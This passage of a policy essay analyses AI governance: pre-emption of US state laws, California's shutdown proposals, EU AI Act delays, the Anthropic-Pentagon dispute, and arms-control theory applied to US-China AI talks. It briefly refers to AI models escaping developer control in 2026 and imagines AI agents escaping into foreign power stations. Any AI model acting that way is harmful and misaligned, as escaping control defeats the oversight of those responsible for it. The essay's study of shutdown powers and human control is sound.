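Much of the argument in Congress is about whether federal law should pre-empt state AI laws. Supporters of pre-emption have a reasonable case, since companies sell the same model in every state, fifty sets of rules would be expensive to follow, and voters in Ohio have no say over what California requires. But supporters have often proposed to remove state rules without putting much in their place. In 2025 Republicans wanted a ten-year ban on state AI regulation (TIME, *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*). The Senate rejected the ban 99 to 1 (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025, *The State of State AI Law*).

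Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered several federal agencies, including the Justice Department, to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws. He also told the Commerce Department to restrict some broadband funding for states that had such laws, and other agencies to consider withholding grants. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so he had to rely on lawsuits and limits on federal funding. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports opposition in both parties. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, insisted that his state would keep regulating AI, and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon called the order "entirely unenforceable".

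The order didn't stop states from passing laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later that month, and Illinois passed its own law the following summer. Democrats control the legislature and the governor's office in California, New York and Illinois, so supporters of these laws needed no votes from the president's party. State politicians also get less blame if the country falls behind China. Phillips-Robins and Singer add that state legislators hoped their laws would become national standards in practice while Congress did nothing. This is plausible, since no company wants to train a separate model for one state.

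State laws have weaknesses, however. Bullock points out that Elon Musk's xAI complies with California's law by publishing a bare-bones framework, and the state has no realistic way to demand a better one. Illinois will require audits but gave no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for them, so Bullock expects auditors to compete by being lenient. He thinks only the federal government has the staff and legal authority to run a serious programme.

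Bullock would therefore accept a strong federal law that replaced only the three state laws on frontier models. The June draft went further. It would have displaced any state law "specifically regulating" how companies develop AI models, for three years unless Congress renewed the provision. No court has interpreted that phrase in a pre-emption law. Trahan's office acknowledged that the draft would displace a California law on disclosing training data. The revised FRONTIER Act leaves stronger state laws in place. That should please Democrats, but it removes what many Republicans and companies most wanted from a federal law.

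### California from veto to shutdown power

California's first attempt, Senate Bill 1047, reached Governor Newsom in 2024. It would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down, made developers liable for critical harms their models caused, and made cloud companies monitor their customers' AI development. Critics feared it would hurt open-source developers, who can't shut down copies that other people have downloaded. Newsom vetoed the bill, calling it "well-intentioned" but not the best way to protect the public.

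Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. One of its leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had prominently opposed the bill. Another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Even this group warned in June 2025 of "potentially irreversible harms" and concluded that the industry needed independent evaluation. But a CalMatters story published by KPBS describes SB 53, the law Newsom signed that autumn, as a compromise that required transparency instead of giving the state control. The law also requires the state's technology department to recommend updates every year, according to the California Governor's Office (2025).

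A second panel reported in November 2026, after that summer's escapes and cyberattacks. It proposed most of what Newsom had vetoed and went further in some respects.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | Panel's proposals (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Vetoed | Law | Need legislation |
| Outside testing | Required | Not required | Required, by auditors the state licenses |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to do it | No rule | Developers must be able to do it, and the state could order it |
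| Using AI to build AI | No limit | No limit | The state could cap it |

*California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that the state, rather than the companies, would set the baseline standards, and that auditors would test models during training and development as well as after release. CalMatters reports that companies would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical incident. The panel also suggested that officials assign auditors to companies. Rif Saurous of METR had told state senators that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the developers who hire them.

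The shutdown power comes with more safeguards than June's export controls on Anthropic's models. As UA.News describes the proposal, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that would work, lift the order once the danger had passed, and investigate afterwards. A state shutdown could still cause a conflict with the federal government, for example if a federal agency relied on the model.

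Some of these proposals will probably become law. The legislature returns on 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". California's experience fits Kingdon's theory well. Scott Wiener's 2024 bill failed, but its ideas were ready when the incidents of 2026 changed the politics. Wiener has since won a seat in Congress.

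### Europe legislated early and then delayed

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024 without waiting for an AI disaster. In July 2026, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed when several of the Act's rules take effect. The longest delays are for "high-risk" systems, which could seriously harm people's safety or rights. The dates below come from Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers keep up to date.

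| Rule | Original start | Final date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Fines for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
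| Ban on systems that make sexual images of people without consent | Not in the original Act | 2 December 2026 |

The official explanation for the delay is that companies could not tell how to comply. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow, and by October 2026 they had published only one. Many national authorities were late too. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the delay was "not about backing down from the rules". But TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* mentions lobbying by American and European companies and objections from Washington. Both explanations are probably partly true, since missing standards give lobbyists a good argument for delay.

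Some critics think the delay did too little. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act's demands on high-risk systems are excessive and that the delay only gave Brussels more time. The new dates are at least fixed and don't depend on the standards being ready, though legislators could amend them again.

Some effects of the delay will outlast it. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start falls under them only if its design later changes significantly. A company that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore avoid the rules for years. Under the original dates, it would have had to comply from the start.

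The Omnibus left the duties on frontier developers in place, and in August 2026, as planned, the Commission gained the power to fine those developers. Whether the duties constrain anyone now depends on how the Commission uses that power. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 29 European experts in 2024. They largely agreed that lasting AI rules would depend more on implementation and enforcement than on technical detail or scope. Few of the experts came from industry, but the missed deadlines suggest they were right.

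### China binds its companies

The Chinese government faces fewer obstacles to imposing limits on companies. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow rules issued by the Cyberspace Administration and six other agencies. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must complete a security assessment and register its algorithms. Providers must also block prohibited content, including anything that incites people to overthrow the socialist system.

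These rules restrict companies, but much of their purpose is to protect the Communist Party's control over information. They also don't apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the public, so they don't cover the internal use that caused much of the trouble at American developers.

No opposition party or independent court can block the Chinese government, so it can act quickly, but nobody can hold it to a limit on itself. China's 2021 personal information law formally covers state bodies, but when one breaks it, the remedy is an order from a higher body or the regulator to correct the violation. A Chinese company that refused to let the army use its model for surveillance would have little hope of winning in court.

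### Europe's national security exemption

Democratic governments also avoid binding themselves on security matters. Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act exempts systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. According to *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Vogiatzoglou, 2024), member states had sought such wording for years. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the national security exception in EU law covers only purely governmental activity, so EU rules apply when a government involves private companies. Member states responded by proposing a broader exemption in a privacy regulation, then put almost the same text into the AI Act. Because that text also covers private suppliers, it arguably conflicts with the court's ruling.

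The word "exclusively" narrows the exemption, so a system used by both an intelligence service and an ordinary police force must comply with the Act. To avoid the rules, a supplier would have to build a separate version for the intelligence service, which may not be worth the expense. EU privacy law can still apply, for example when an agency uses personal data that a phone company collected.

The greater danger is that governments interpret national security too broadly. EU countries have no common definition, and Vogiatzoglou notes fears that some will use the exemption for matters such as border control. Until someone brings a case, the Commission and national authorities will decide how strictly to apply it, and some of those authorities answer to the governments that wanted the exemption.

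### The American memorandum

The United States relies mostly on instructions from the president. On 5 June 2026, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which directs military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It replaced a Biden administration memorandum that focused on civil rights and privacy.

NSPM-11 contains some limits on the government. AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that agencies may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance of Americans. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the civil liberties group EPIC, accuses the administration of giving "lip service" to constitutional rights. The rule on surveillance adds little, because it bans only what was already illegal.

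Trump also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its main directive on autonomous weapons. The 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That wording can be interpreted in many ways, and the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress.

The memorandum is much stricter with suppliers. According to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*, agencies must use contract terms to prevent any company from disabling, degrading or materially changing an AI system the agencies depend on. They must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Many people took this as aimed at Anthropic.

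The defence law Congress passed in December 2025 requires intelligence agencies to track the safety, effectiveness and fairness of their AI models. This obliges agencies to know more about their systems but rules out few uses.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks. It did not allow the models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on "all lawful use", and Anthropic refused.

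On 27 February 2026 Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from federal supply chains. Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk on 3 March. His department then ordered its products removed from department systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

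Part of the Pentagon's position is easy to defend. Voters elect the government, not Anthropic, to decide how the armed forces operate. A commander also can't depend on a system that might refuse an order during an operation. But "lawful" covers a great deal, because legislators wrote most surveillance law before software could read and connect millions of people's records. If Congress doesn't update the law, a supplier's conditions may be one of the few limits left.

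The government had used two statutes, and the courts disagreed about the result. One statute concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and on 27 August a federal judge in California ruled that it did not cover a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the judge also found the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out.

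The other statute covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2 to 1 that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but held that the case depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, warned that the government could now punish any contractor that enforced restrictions the government disliked. National Law Review adds that even the ability to update software, or to cut off a customer who hasn't paid, might qualify as a risk.

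In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

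Whatever the court decides, a supplier's conditions are a weak substitute for law. They bind the government only while it wants that supplier's product, and a rival may offer the same service with fewer conditions. But they have some force when the product is much better than the alternatives. Lau and colleagues reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) kept its access to Anthropic's Mythos model under a limited waiver, despite the ban.

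### Powers that outlast an emergency

Governments often gain powers in a crisis and keep some of them afterwards, a pattern known as the ratchet effect. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economist Robert Higgs argued that this explains much of the growth of the US government in the twentieth century. The government took on new powers during each war or depression and later gave up some but rarely all of them, so it was larger at the start of each crisis than it had been before the previous one.

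Higgs thought that new agencies and the groups that benefited from them would defend the powers, that courts would leave behind useful precedents, and that the public would get used to a larger government. Governments can also use an old power for a new purpose. In 1917 Congress passed a law giving the president authority over trade with wartime enemies. Franklin Roosevelt used that law in peacetime, in March 1933, to close every bank in the United States. The export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 were a similar improvisation.

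The PATRIOT Act is a good test of the theory because Congress tried to prevent a ratchet. It passed this surveillance law about six weeks after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, with one vote against it in the Senate. Some members worried about abuse, so Congress set 16 of the law's provisions to expire at the end of 2005. After some short extensions, it made 14 of the 16 permanent in March 2006.

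Congress kept expiry dates on the other two provisions. One of them, Section 215, let investigators demand business records. The NSA used it to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, which the public learned only in 2013 from Edward Snowden, a former contractor. A federal oversight board reported the next year that it had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. In 2015 Congress had to act because Section 215 was about to expire, and it voted to end bulk collection under the section. The section lapsed in March 2020, more than 18 years after the September 11 attacks.

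This mostly supports Higgs, since 14 of the 16 temporary powers became permanent and the most controversial one lasted far longer than planned. But the expiry date eventually helped opponents of bulk collection, who would otherwise have depended on Congress choosing to take up the subject.

A ratchet can also preserve useful rules, such as the authority over new drugs that American regulators gained after the sulfanilamide deaths. People who want durable limits on AI companies hope for a similar effect. They would need to write a law that keeps the limits on companies in place but lets officials' emergency powers expire.

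### Leicht, Cowen and the need for a state

In his essay *Locked Down* (August 2026), Anton Leicht expects fears about AI security to concentrate power in the executive, gradually and mostly without bad intentions. Officials start by asking companies for a say in security decisions, though they have little legal authority to demand one, and companies agree because they fear something worse. Under the review order of June 2026, the NSA then sees new models before anyone else. Even if it can't forbid a release, it can take longer over its tests or raise a concern at the last moment.

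Secrecy would strengthen the trend. Once officials classify the important information, intelligence agencies can argue that only they know enough to make decisions, and outsiders can't check whether that is true. Leicht also thinks the government could keep control of AI more easily than it could with earlier technologies, because it could use the best models to watch competitors and monitor chips, and so keep everyone else behind.

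Some later events fit Leicht's argument. For example, the Director of National Intelligence leads the Super Intelligence Force. But the Force has also told developers to hire outside auditors, and the export controls on Anthropic lasted only 18 days. Leicht would probably reply that officials often overreach and then retreat only partway. That makes his prediction hard to disprove in the short term. A government review that published its criteria and stayed within them would be better evidence against it.

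In *A simple model of AI governance*, a short post on Marginal Revolution in March 2026, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that he trusts private companies with powerful AI more than any government. But he expects a federal government that feels it has no control to "lunge and take over the whole thing". He therefore favours permanent interference that does some good for safety and gives officials some control, and the feeling of it, but not too much.

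The events of June fit Cowen's model well, since officials turned to force only after Amodei had refused a voluntary withdrawal. The Pentagon dispute fits less well, because Anthropic had already given the military far more access than its rivals had, and officials still would not accept two restrictions. Cowen and Leicht mainly differ on whether giving officials a limited say satisfies them or helps them take more, and two disputes with one unusual administration are too little evidence to settle that.

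Both men have to account for the need to stop a dangerous developer. An auditor can publish a warning and an engineer can resign, but only a state can order a company to switch off a model and enforce the order. Bullock argues that the government can't build the necessary expertise in a few days. If it has no trained staff and no clear law when an emergency comes, officials will probably improvise, as they did in June. A state too weak to act in normal times may therefore be more dangerous in a crisis.

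Leicht largely accepts this. He thinks the security risks are real and more government control is unavoidable, so his remedies are meant to divide power within the state and keep some of it outside the state.

### Keeping the power to stop a model under control

A statute can define in advance who may stop a model, on what evidence and for how long. Without one, officials can change their demands from week to week, as Anthropic found in June. Leicht wants Congress to pass a law soon, even an imperfect one, because legislatures that act in a panic tend to give the executive more power. He cites the PATRIOT Act as an example. His argument is strongest for a law that is easy to correct. A hasty law that displaced state rules for years could do more harm than waiting.

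Courts can enforce such a statute, but they are slow. Anthropic waited almost six months for its first final ruling on the Pentagon's ban, and the June export controls ended before any court had decided whether they were legal. California's panel found a sensible compromise, in which a shutdown takes effect at once but a judge can suspend it soon afterwards. The judge would also need evidence, and the hearing may be of little use if officials can keep that evidence secret from the developer.

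An expiry date means that a power's supporters have to pass legislation to keep it, rather than its opponents having to pass legislation to end it. The supporters need the House, the Senate and usually the president. If the power is permanent, its opponents need all three, or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. But an expiry date is only an effective limit if the power stops when the law expires. Section 702, a law that permits surveillance of foreigners abroad, lapsed on 12 June 2026 after Congress failed to agree on renewing it. According to Lau and colleagues, intelligence agencies were still expected to continue the surveillance under existing certifications until March 2027.

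An expiry date on a limit helps the people the limit restricts. Legislators could make emergency shutdown powers expire every two or three years while keeping audit and reporting duties permanent.

Leicht also wants to keep civilian agencies involved, especially the Commerce Department's testing centre, so that AI policy does not fall entirely to the intelligence agencies. Members of Congress can question a civilian agency in public much more easily than the NSA. He likes the idea of an incident investigator similar to the National Transportation Safety Board, which can compel evidence about accidents but can't regulate anyone. Such an investigator has less reason to hide a regulator's mistakes. But involving more agencies doesn't help much by itself. The Treasury, the Commerce Department and the White House all had a part in the June decisions, which were still secretive and confusing.

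Outside evaluators could weaken the claim that only intelligence agencies understand the dangers. Leicht thinks they could build expertise faster than the government and become hard to replace. But they can't stop a model or protect themselves from a hostile president, and officials can shut them out if they depend on security clearances. Evaluators can give courts and legislators useful independent evidence, but can't substitute for them.

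For limits on companies, a statute with quick court review looks like the most valuable of these remedies, because the others work much better once such a statute exists. Officials who break limits on the government's own use of AI may also control the evidence, so those limits would also need an inspector with access to classified systems and a duty to report to Congress, as well as protection for staff who reveal violations.

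### Applying the five tests to governments

There are few large AI developers, and a single law from Congress or the EU can cover all those in its territory. A limit on government use would mainly affect a few dozen military, intelligence and police agencies. But passing a law in Washington requires agreement among many people who can each block it.

Compliance is much easier to check in companies than in intelligence agencies. A regulator can require a developer to open its records, but an agency can classify its own. The public learned of the bulk phone records programme from a leak, about seven years after a secret court first approved it under Section 215.

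Companies and government agencies can both avoid some limits by finding alternatives. A company can move some work abroad if one country's rules are too strict, though few would give up the American or European market. A government agency that can't get what it wants from one developer can turn to another or adapt an open-weight model itself. A law that forbids a use of AI is therefore much harder for an agency to avoid than a restriction in one supplier's contract.

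Governments do worst on who bears the burden. Most of the burden of restricting companies falls on people other than the legislators, but restricting the state removes options that ministers and generals may believe they need, and those officials also advise legislators on what is safe. Article 2(3) and NSPM-11 are roughly what one would expect as a result.

How long a limit lasts depends on its legal form. A president can replace a memorandum in a day, as Trump did with Biden's. A statute lasts longer, but legislators can soften it before it takes full effect, as the EU's delays show. Constitutional rights are even harder to remove, and courts can apply them to new technology. In June 2026, for example, the US Supreme Court ruled that police conducted a search when they used a "geofence" warrant to get phone location data from Google.

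Officials can always argue against limiting their own military by saying that a rival will build the weapon they give up, and they may sometimes be right. That argument would be weaker if the rival had accepted the same limit and others could check that it was complying.

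## Can states agree to limit AI together?

Rival governments rarely accept the same limit and let each other check it. In 2016, the world spent about 2.2% of its economic output on armed forces. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) calls the rarity of arms agreements puzzling, since two rivals who agreed to arm less could keep the same balance of power and save the money. Political scientists have mostly studied this problem in warships and missiles, but much of their reasoning also applies to AI.

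### When one country's safety threatens another

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis explained that states that only want to be left alone can still end up in an arms race, because many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same ships could raid any coast or cut off any colony, whatever the British intended. Similarly, an AI model that helps engineers find and fix weaknesses in their own country's networks can also find weaknesses in a rival's.

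Jervis compared the problem to a stag hunt. If every hunter stays at his post, they all eat well, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Everyone prefers the stag, yet each hunter will leave if he expects someone else to. Two governments that feared losing control of AI more than losing the race would be in this situation and would mainly need to reassure each other. If each would still rather win alone, they are in the same prisoner's dilemma as competing companies, and reassurance won't be enough.

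Officials can also forget that restraint is possible. Jervis quotes a British army memo from 1903 on whether to build a railway towards the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo favoured building, after comparing what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did. It left out the possibility that neither would.

Jervis thought that states cooperate more easily when being cheated would not ruin them, because they can wait and see. Inspections help, and so does splitting a large bargain into small steps, so that each side can see whether the other has kept its word before risking more. But he warned against being too understanding. In the 1930s British leaders treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances, and that policy helped destroy Europe.

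### Promises that nobody can enforce

An agreement can fail even if each side knows exactly what the other wants. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon imagined two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can make a believable promise to leave the other alone. Repeated dealings don't help, because whoever gets shot can't retaliate. This is a commitment problem, in which nobody believes a promise that its maker would later gain by breaking.

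Suppose two countries are dividing something worth 100, and each would lose 15 in a war over it. If the country that attacks first has a 60% chance of winning everything, attacking first is worth 60 − 15 = 45. An even split gives each country 50, so neither has a reason to attack. If the chance of winning is 70% instead, attacking first is worth 55. No division of 100 gives both countries at least 55, so at least one will always be tempted to attack, even though a war would destroy 30 of the total value.

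Fearon doubted that leaders often face such an extreme case, and noted that they did not reason this way even in July 1914. He thought a shift in power over time was a more common cause of war. A country that is falling behind may attack while it still can, because its rival can't credibly promise not to use its greater strength later. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to AI and argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of war shortly before one country builds superintelligence. The risk depends heavily on how decisive leaders expect the technology to be, since a few months' lead in ordinary software would give a rival little reason to start a war.

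Secrecy can also make agreement harder. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at 50%. Japan might have won concessions by showing its strength, but revealing its war plans would have made them less likely to work.

### How much inspection is enough?

A treaty can work without trust if countries expect to lose more than they gain by cheating. Suppose a country that secretly breaks a limit gains 10 if nobody notices and loses 30 if it is caught. If the chance of detection is p, the expected value of cheating is 10(1 − p) − 30p, or 10 − 40p, which is negative only if p is above 1 in 4. Inspectors could therefore deter cheating even if they would miss most violations.

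To deter cheating, detection has to be more likely when a state would gain more by cheating. If secretly training a decisive model were worth 100 instead of 10, the chance of detection would have to be above about 77%. A heavier penalty would lower that figure, but the usual penalty between states is that the others abandon the agreement too, which may not hurt a country that has already gained a large lead.

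Better inspections would make cheating easier to detect, but inspectors also see things that have nothing to do with the treaty. Suppose the agreement is worth 12 to each country before counting any secrets it exposes, and there are four ways to check compliance:

| Method | Chance of detection | Expected gain from cheating | Value of secrets exposed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and spies | 10% | 6 | 0 | Countries cheat |
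| Announced visits to a few sites | 20% | 2 | 5 | Countries cheat |
| Visits to any site at any time | 40% | −6 | 15 | Countries refuse to sign |
| Sensors that report only violations | 30% | −2 | 4 | The agreement holds |

Visits at any time would deter cheating, but each country would lose secrets worth 15 to get an agreement worth 12. Without the sensors in the last row, the two countries would not reach an agreement, even though both want one.

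Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off and argue that it explains most of the failures they studied. Fear of cheating alone doesn't explain them, because a state can always prove it is complying by allowing enough inspection. In their model, if inspections revealed nothing else of military use, rivals could agree on a limit however tempting it was to cheat.

Iraq is their clearest example. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office that had concealed the weapons. That office also protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his refusals as evidence that he was hiding weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

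The great powers limited large warships between the world wars. The ships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them. Limits on aircraft would have needed inspectors, because a factory that made civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have shown how little war material it had in stock.

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their intermediate-range land-based missiles. The Americans had first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised they couldn't let Soviet inspectors into their own most sensitive factories. The two sides settled on closer inspection of a single production site, where inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without learning the details of other missiles.

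Satellites can find an AI data centre, but they can't show whether its chips are training a banned model or running a permitted one. Inspections could expose company secrets at many data centres and military secrets at some. Barnett expects some governments to keep inspectors out of military data centres, though they would also need to convince rivals that they had no large hidden data centres. He suggests that, as a last resort, states could switch off their chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. This would expose few secrets, but the states would lose all the economic benefits of running the chips.

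### What three nuclear and biological treaties achieved

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow in June 1963 and signed a nuclear test-ban treaty in August. Fear of another crisis probably helped, but the scope of the ban depended largely on what each side could check. The treaty covered only tests that other countries could detect from a distance. Underground tests were hard to tell from earthquakes, and both countries continued them after the treaty left them out because the two governments could not agree on how many inspections to allow.

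In the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, while five nuclear powers could keep theirs. The superpowers had done most to promote the treaty, but much of the burden fell on other countries. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020) argues that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance. Like the test-ban treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows members to withdraw, and they must give three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. The great majority of members have never built one, so a treaty that allows withdrawal can still restrain many countries.

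The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme, which Russia acknowledged in 1992. Negotiators later spent years on a system of inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001, partly to protect its biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. AI models are more like germs than missiles, since they are easy to copy and hide, and peaceful research can look much like weapons work.

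Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants stability while its adversaries want to overturn the existing order. The 1987 missile treaty is evidence against this, because the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a whole category of missiles under it while they were still rivals. But the treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of violating it.

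Rivals can also sign the same agreement for different reasons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) distinguishes between states that negotiate for disarmament, for stability and for advantage, and finds that policymakers have often pursued several of these at once. An American president could sign an AI agreement to preserve a lead, and a Chinese president could sign it to gain time. They would disagree about the terms, but a narrow agreement might still suit both.

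### What Trump and Xi agreed

According to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), the talks planned for September would be the first on AI between the US and China under the current Trump administration. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators interpreted American interest in talks as fear of losing the lead. If each side treats willingness to talk as weakness, both have a reason to appear reluctant.

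Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which announced a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting incidents, but neither limits what a country may build.

Trump told reporters that the United States won't be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said. He put the American lead at a year or more, but Raschka put China's best open-weight model only about three months behind. If Chinese leaders believe the smaller figure, they will expect better terms than Trump thinks he needs to offer.

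The dialogue could still address dangers neither government wants. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested discussing AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. These problems look more like the stag hunt than the prisoner's dilemma, since an escaped agent could harm both countries.

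On 19 November Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Bessent then told CNBC they had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decisions AI makes and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also cites the account from Xinhua, China's state news agency, in which Xi spoke more generally of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks mentioned the military agreement.

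In November 2024, by contrast, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House's written summary included this. That promise was not a treaty either, but its subject was clear. Bessent's version covers far more decisions, and nobody has defined "involved" or "major".

An earlier dispute shows why written terms matter. The White House said in September that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. If the two governments can't give the same account of an agreement about a name, they will find it much harder to do so for an agreement about a commander's duties in a war.

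Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI to help it decide faster than its adversaries. He warned that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on its recommendations. An officer who approves a target after looking at a screen for three seconds is arguably involved in the decision. Liao expects fatal mistakes to continue until a catastrophic one forces governments to reconsider.

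### Agreements among larger groups

In November, six governments and ten companies signed a pledge called the Paris Call. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta. The pledge also sets no deadlines or common risk limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Without the United States and China, it can do little about a race between them.

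Talks on autonomous weapons have included most of the important military powers, but they have been slow. After 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed on 21 November to start developing international rules, The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

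Two days later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework on AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). China also wants the UN to have a central role. VOA reports that Trump, speaking in Shenzhen, opposed "any form of globalist regulation". A general framework might pass without American support, but it would not restrain the United States, which has the most capable models.

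The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries that ratify it are legally bound to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. But the convention does not cover national defence, and it lets countries exempt activities that protect their national security. China took no part in negotiating it. The convention could still give citizens some protection from their own governments, which was its main purpose, but it was not designed to slow an arms race.

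### From a phone line to sabotage

Some proposals go well beyond anything these governments have agreed to. The table compares five of them by what each country would give up and what its rivals would need to check.

| Proposal | What each country gives up | What rivals need to check |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Some secrecy after an accident | Very little |
| Narrow ban, such as no AI control over nuclear launches | One military option | How commanders make decisions |
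| Mutual chip monitoring | Secrecy about where its chips are and how it uses them | Large data centres, including military ones |
| Halt above a compute threshold | More capable models | Data centres, chip factories and research |
| Deterrence by threatened sabotage | Nothing by agreement | How close a rival is to a decisive lead |

An incident channel is cheap and could be very valuable. If an American company's AI agents escaped into Chinese power stations, officials in Beijing would have little time to work out whether it was an accident or an attack. The main objection is that a channel works only if governments use it honestly. The Soviet Union kept quiet about Chernobyl until Sweden detected the radiation, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. A government also can't warn anyone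 about an incident that a company hasn't reported to it.

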